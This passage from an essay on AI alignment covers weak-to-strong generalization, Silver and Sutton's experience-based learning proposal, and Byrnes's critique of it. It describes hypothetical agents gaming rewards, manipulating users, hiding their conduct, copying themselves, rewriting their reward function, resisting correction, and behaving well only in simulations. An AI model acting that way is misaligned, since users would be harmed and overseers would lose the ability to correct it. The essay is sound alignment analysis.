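A designer filtering ratings for omission bias would have to tell these cases apart. If a rater would not run over the person on the road, a judge model that followed Rachels might set D at 0.9, and one that followed Foot might set it at 0.1. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the same rating would then have a weight of 0.018 or 0.98. Twenty labelled examples could not settle which is right, because people who disagree about the rescuers would label the examples differently.

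### Whether explaining an intuition discredits it

Some consequentialists think that psychology can settle the dispute. One explanation of omission bias is that omissions are harder to prove than actions and less likely to bring punishment, so people have learned or evolved to worry more about what they do than about what they allow. A debunking argument uses an explanation of this kind to discredit a belief:

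1. People hold the belief because of a certain process.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The fact that people hold the belief is therefore no evidence for it.

Peter Singer (2005) argued in this way about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Many people would divert it onto a track where it kills one, but would not push a man in front of it to stop it. Drawing on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, Singer suggested that people evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters because their ancestors could hurt one another only at close range. He thought it morally unimportant whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, and concluded that people should not rely on the aversion.

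Selim Berker (2009) objected that the science contributes little to such arguments. Brain scans and evolutionary history may show which feature of a case people respond to, but they cannot show that it is morally irrelevant, which takes a moral judgement. Someone who thinks it matters whether a person causes harm with their own hands could accept every scientific finding and still reject the conclusion.

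The argument may also undermine consequentialism itself. Sharon Street (2006) pointed out that evolution has influenced people's most basic values, including the conviction that pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, consequentialists lose the beliefs they start from. Singer answers that natural selection does not easily explain equal concern for strangers, so this concern is more likely to come from reason. Even if he is right, his answer defends only the impartial part of consequentialism, because evolution can easily explain why people think their own pain is bad.

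Debunking a judgment by explaining its cause works best when the person already agrees that the cause is irrelevant. Buyers who learned that the digits of their social security numbers had raised their bids would be unlikely to defend the higher bids. People who learned that they condemn actions more than omissions mainly because actions are easier to prove might give up the distinction, or might still accept it for Quinn's reason. If a pattern counts as an error when people would correct it on reflection, they should know its origin before they decide whether to correct it.

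### When a stronger model sees past its supervisor's errors

Filtering ratings requires a person or a model that can recognise the bias. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a capable model might see past its supervisor's mistakes without this help. At OpenAI, they used a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a large one to stand in for a future system that people cannot fully check. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

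(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already learned good concepts for these tasks from human text, so the labels only need to indicate which ones to use. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to learning what people want.

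Later research has mostly examined why the student improves on its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if trained too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training.

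The kind of error matters as well. For linear regression, a simple form of prediction that allows exact results, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that the student copies the supervisor's error in full in the patterns it learns and filters out the supervisor's random noise in the patterns it does not learn. If the supervisor cannot detect something, the student discards information it could otherwise have used. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the errors that get through depend on the student, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from.

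### Whether it could discard values in the same way

None of these mechanisms depends on whether the supervisor was mistaken. A student tends to lose whatever is rare, irregular or hard for it to represent, and a human value can be all three.

Suppose people label 1,000 decisions. In 950 of them they approve of the option that causes less harm, and in 50 they reject it because it would mean killing someone. A student model with a strong concept of total harm might treat the 50 labels as noise and learn to minimise harm. It would then behave just like a student that had correctly ignored 50 careless labels. If the student also had a clear concept of killing and enough examples, it would probably learn the exception, but it would learn a consistent mistake just as easily. Training would therefore tend to preserve errors that the labellers share and remove values that they express rarely or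 inconsistently. This goes beyond what researchers have shown, because their experiments and proofs concern tasks with correct answers.

Two things make the loss of values less likely. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so a student might restore a value that hurried raters had failed to express. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to represent human behaviour much more clearly than their student represented the behaviour of the small model that supervised it. Such models could imitate their supervisors more easily, which would preserve the supervisors' values along with their errors.

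A designer cannot tell from the share of the gap recovered whether a student has lost a value, because computing that share requires correct answers, and Rachels and Foot would give different answers for the 50 decisions about killing. The designer could instead collect the cases where the student departs from its supervisors, look for shared features, and ask people whether they accept the departures after hearing reasons on both sides. If most of the cases involved killing, the student would probably have dropped a moral distinction rather than stopped copying random slips. But people can only do this for decisions they understand, and Burns and colleagues were concerned with systems that might write a million lines of code too complicated for anyone to evaluate. For such work, the designer would have to assume that the student keeps the values it showed in simpler cases.

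## A proposal to replace human data with experience and user feedback

A model that learns from people's labels and ratings can absorb their mistakes, and someone has to recognise those mistakes to remove them. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, want to depend less on human judgement from the start. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose that AI agents learn mainly by acting in the world and measuring what happens. People would still choose the goals, and their feedback would adjust which measurements count.

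### Why human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reach competence in many tasks. They doubt that it can take a system much further, because the human record lacks theorems nobody has proved and drugs nobody has tried. One of their examples of learning from experience instead is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and produced another 100 million by trial and error.

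Ratings also limit what an agent can learn. An expert usually rates an agent's health advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". If the expert underrates a good idea, training discourages it and the agent never learns that it works. Silver and Sutton would replace such ratings with "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake, which is still a human opinion, but one about the result rather than the plan.

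Silver and Sutton also worry about inherited errors. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

This works for physics because a false theory eventually makes a prediction that fails. Moral errors are harder to catch this way. An agent trained on the writings of a slave-owning society would have learned that slavery was acceptable, and no physical measurement would have corrected it. Reports of suffering might have, but only if someone had first decided that slaves' reports counted.

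### A fitness goal, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to improve his fitness. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network computes a reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For this goal, it might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent considers suggestions such as a local gym or a health podcast, predicts how each would change these measurements, and learns from what happens.

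The man expresses his preference when he states the goal. The network's choice of measurements adds a further judgement about what fitness consists of, which he may never notice. Human habits are dropped when the agent searches for whatever improves the readings. If trainers usually recommend stretching before a run, but stretching doesn't change heart rate, sleep or steps, the agent has no reason to recommend it.

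The same search can remove things he cares about. Say he has dinner with friends two evenings a week, and the agent compares two plans.

| | Keep the dinners | Replace them with exercise and early nights |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps a day (thousands) | 2 | 4 |
| Extra sleep a night (hours) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dinners with friends a week | 2 | 0 |
| Reward at one point per thousand steps and per hour of sleep | 2 | 4.5 |
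| Reward with two more points for each dinner | 6 | 4.5 |

With the first reward, the agent recommends giving up the dinners. The man complains, and the network uses his dissatisfaction to adjust the reward. Changing the weights on steps and sleep is not enough, because the second plan is better on both and scores higher with any positive weights. The network has to add a term for the dinners, and if each dinner is worth more than 1.25 points, the agent recommends keeping them.

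Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. At the upper level the network adjusts the reward to satisfy the user, and at the lower level the agent maximises that reward. They hope this will let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of learning.

Errors are also hard to tell from preferences at the upper level. In the first weeks of training, a man with sore legs may say that he is miserable. The network should give the complaint little weight if he will later be glad that he kept going, but much more if he has discovered that he hates running. The complaint sounds the same in both cases. A report from someone who has lived with a plan is better evidence than an expert's guess about it, but a designer still has to decide when the man's verdict counts, as with the cafeteria customer's cake.

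The other example is a user who wants to learn Spanish, with exam results as the reward. The agent could abandon the order in which textbooks introduce grammar, which may be only a convention among teachers. But suppose the user wants to talk to her grandmother in Seville. An exam measures only part of that, so the agent may treat practice at family gossip as wasted time. Her feedback can restore only the preferences whose loss she notices. She can complain if the lessons bore her, but if she doesn't know that some of her grandmother's expressions exist, she can't complain that the agent has left them out.

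### What Byrnes thinks such an agent would want

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience but expects this plan for steering it to fail. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the technical problem as knowing what code to write to make an AI pursue a given aim or care about a given thing. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to do this for the kind of agents Silver and Sutton describe, and that by default such agents would not care whether people live or die.

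Byrnes starts from what an agent learns by watching people. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for an ice cream learns that queueing is a way to get one. Most people also feel, at least faintly, that queueing is the proper thing to do, because they want to fit in and follow norms for their own sake. Byrnes thinks people are born with this drive as part of their reward function. An agent without it would learn the same facts but use them only to get what it already wanted, so it would push in whenever that worked better than queueing.

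Language models follow human norms for a different reason. They learn by predicting human text, so they reproduce its patterns whether or not they have desires. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they really are nice, with several caveats. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that helpful and honest behaviour is easy to get from these models because they imitate people, and that agents based on reinforcement learning would treat people as a resource to exploit. If he is right, the human data that Silver and Sutton see as a ceiling is also the source of the models' ordinary decency, and an agent trained without it would lack that decency as well as the human errors.

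Byrnes then asks how a very capable agent could raise its reward. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to lengthen his sleep, or force him to exercise and stop him from changing the goal. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn or steal money that might be useful for teaching. These examples are extreme, but the simulated cars for Tartu found the same kind of loophole when they steered into the oncoming lane to get round a stop line.

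### Why feedback may be gamed or come too late

Silver and Sutton expect users' feedback to reveal such behaviour. Byrnes objects that feedback is one more measurement. If a high satisfaction rating raises the reward, the agent can get that rating by helping the user, but also by threatening or manipulating him. Byrnes thinks adjusting the reward at a second level does not solve this, because the network can only choose among reward functions built from the available measurements. He imagines 100 adjustable weights and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks a capable agent would do harm under every one of them.

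Adding points for each dinner is an improvement while the agent can only make suggestions. This objection applies if the agent can also control the man's calendar and messages, because it might then arrange dinners he did not want to attend or record dinners that never took place.

Developers currently train an agent, see what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and to make a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle to plan around, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide what it was doing until nobody could easily switch it off.

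An agent may also resist a correction without ever having maximised the reward its designers chose. It judges a new plan by a learned estimate of the plan's value, because the actual reward arrives only after it acts. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge that taking it would be bad, and so never receive the high reward that would change their minds. Some alcoholics go further and take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. This is sensible for a person, but a designer could not rely on an agent that did the same. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, a penalty given afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

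### What defenders can answer

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone over long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that reasoning unlike human thinking may be harder to interpret, as R1-Zero's was. But they think people could often correct a bad reward function step by step. In the standard example of an AI that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, they argue that signs of human concern would change the reward before the resources were gone. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and say neither method guarantees perfect alignment. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver made a similar point about distress signals and said he did not claim to have the answers.

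This is a reasonable defence of agents that people can still overrule. A fitness program that only sends messages can't attach anything to a paint shaker, and an annoyed user can delete it. But the defence doesn't address Byrnes's main concern, which is an agent that foresees the correction and prevents it. Silver and Sutton also argue that physical experiments, such as trials of a new drug, take time, and that this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. But an agent can deceive its user or steal money online without running any physical experiments.

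A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable agents at all. This is plausible, since an agent that fakes its results is of little use to the company that built it. Byrnes replies that he expects developers to train flagrant lying and cheating out of current models in the usual way, but he thinks that removing cheating they can see would not prepare them for an agent that can hide it.

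Defenders can also question Byrnes's confidence. He considers it all but certain that a powerful agent like this would only pretend to be kind, unless someone invents new techniques. Nobody has yet built such an agent to test, so he relies on reasoning about algorithms and comparisons with people. By his own account, human brains also run a form of reinforcement learning, and most people care about one another. He agrees that a suitable reward function therefore probably exists, but says nobody knows how the relevant part of the human one works. A defender would have to explain what could take its place in an agent, and neither heart rates nor exam results look promising.

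Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and his earlier remarks suggest that he sets a different standard for success. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a 2023 event that alignment need not be flawless. He thought that people and AI agents could live together, as people with different goals already do. Byrnes answers with the example of the European colonisation of the Americas. Europeans would have gained from trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. Sutton's comparison is therefore most convincing for agents that are about as powerful as people, or that care about people.

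### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed investment ever. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan goes further than the 2025 paper, in which AlphaProof began with human proofs, and would remove the imitation that Byrnes credits with making current models decent.

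According to Wired's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver proposes to address safety by developing the technology in simulations, where he says developers will be able to see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. This would be a useful test because an agent that bullied weaker ones would fail it. But an agent that recognised the simulation might behave well only while it was there.

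Sutton gives another reason for caution, though he was discussing training data, not Silver's plan. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with the founders of Oak Lab, he says that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world, and that an agent cannot learn from synthetic data what is going on in other people's minds. An agent might therefore treat simulated people well and still fail to notice what real people object to.

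Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In November they announced funding from Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, but BetaKit could not establish the amount (*Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, 2026).

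Oak Lab's founders leave more room for human knowledge than Ineffable's investors do. Javed says that exposure to human culture should be part of an agent's experience, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. An agent that lived among people could learn their conventions, but Byrnes uses Ahmed's queue to ask whether it would still follow them when it could do better by breaking them. Asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton said he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them.

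Sutton objects that companies correct a language model and then freeze it, but freezing ensures that people use the same model the company tested. Under their plan, a model would keep learning, so it could lose a value or pick up a new error after the tests. This risk has little to do with reward functions. Javed also wants users to be able to teach their own copies without competing with 100,000 others over what the model should learn. This would protect unusual preferences from the majority, but each copy could also learn its user's mistakes.

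### Writing down what to keep

Developers of language models also describe in ordinary words how a model should behave. OpenAI did this in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. The model should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

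Under this principle, a model wouldn't use the paint shaker to raise the man's step count, because he plainly intends to walk. His intentions about the dinners are harder to judge. He may intend to get fit even if he loses most of his social life, or he may never have considered that he could lose it. A model can ask him, which also respects his agency. If he insists on a training plan that is likely to injure him, faithfulness and care conflict, and the model has to use judgement.

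In its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's own flaws and mistakes, or by those of Claude's time and place. A model that met this standard in a slave-owning society could have concluded that slavery was wrong, even if its makers and the people who wrote most of its training text approved of it.

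The constitution calls for much more caution about acting on such conclusions. Claude may reach unusual moral views, but by default it should behave conventionally. If its conclusions seriously conflict with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, it should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Anthropic also places very high priority on Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. If Rachels persuaded Claude that killing is no worse than letting die, Claude could defend that view in a discussion, but it should not run over the person on the road to save five others.

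This assumes that an AI should give people's shared moral views the benefit of the doubt when deciding what to do. Doing so protects values that a clever argument might persuade it to abandon. It also lets widespread moral errors last longer, though Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

Using written principles requires the human data that Ineffable wants to do without. A language model can interpret words such as "intent" and "care" because it has learned from text in which people use them. Byrnes points out that designers write reward functions in code, which has no such words. A designer could include a language model in the reward function to judge the agent's conduct against written principles, but Byrnes expects that any such learned component would only change how the agent games its reward. Developers of language models have a milder version of this problem,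 because they also train on judgements of whether a response fits the principles, and these judgements can be as biased as any other ratings.
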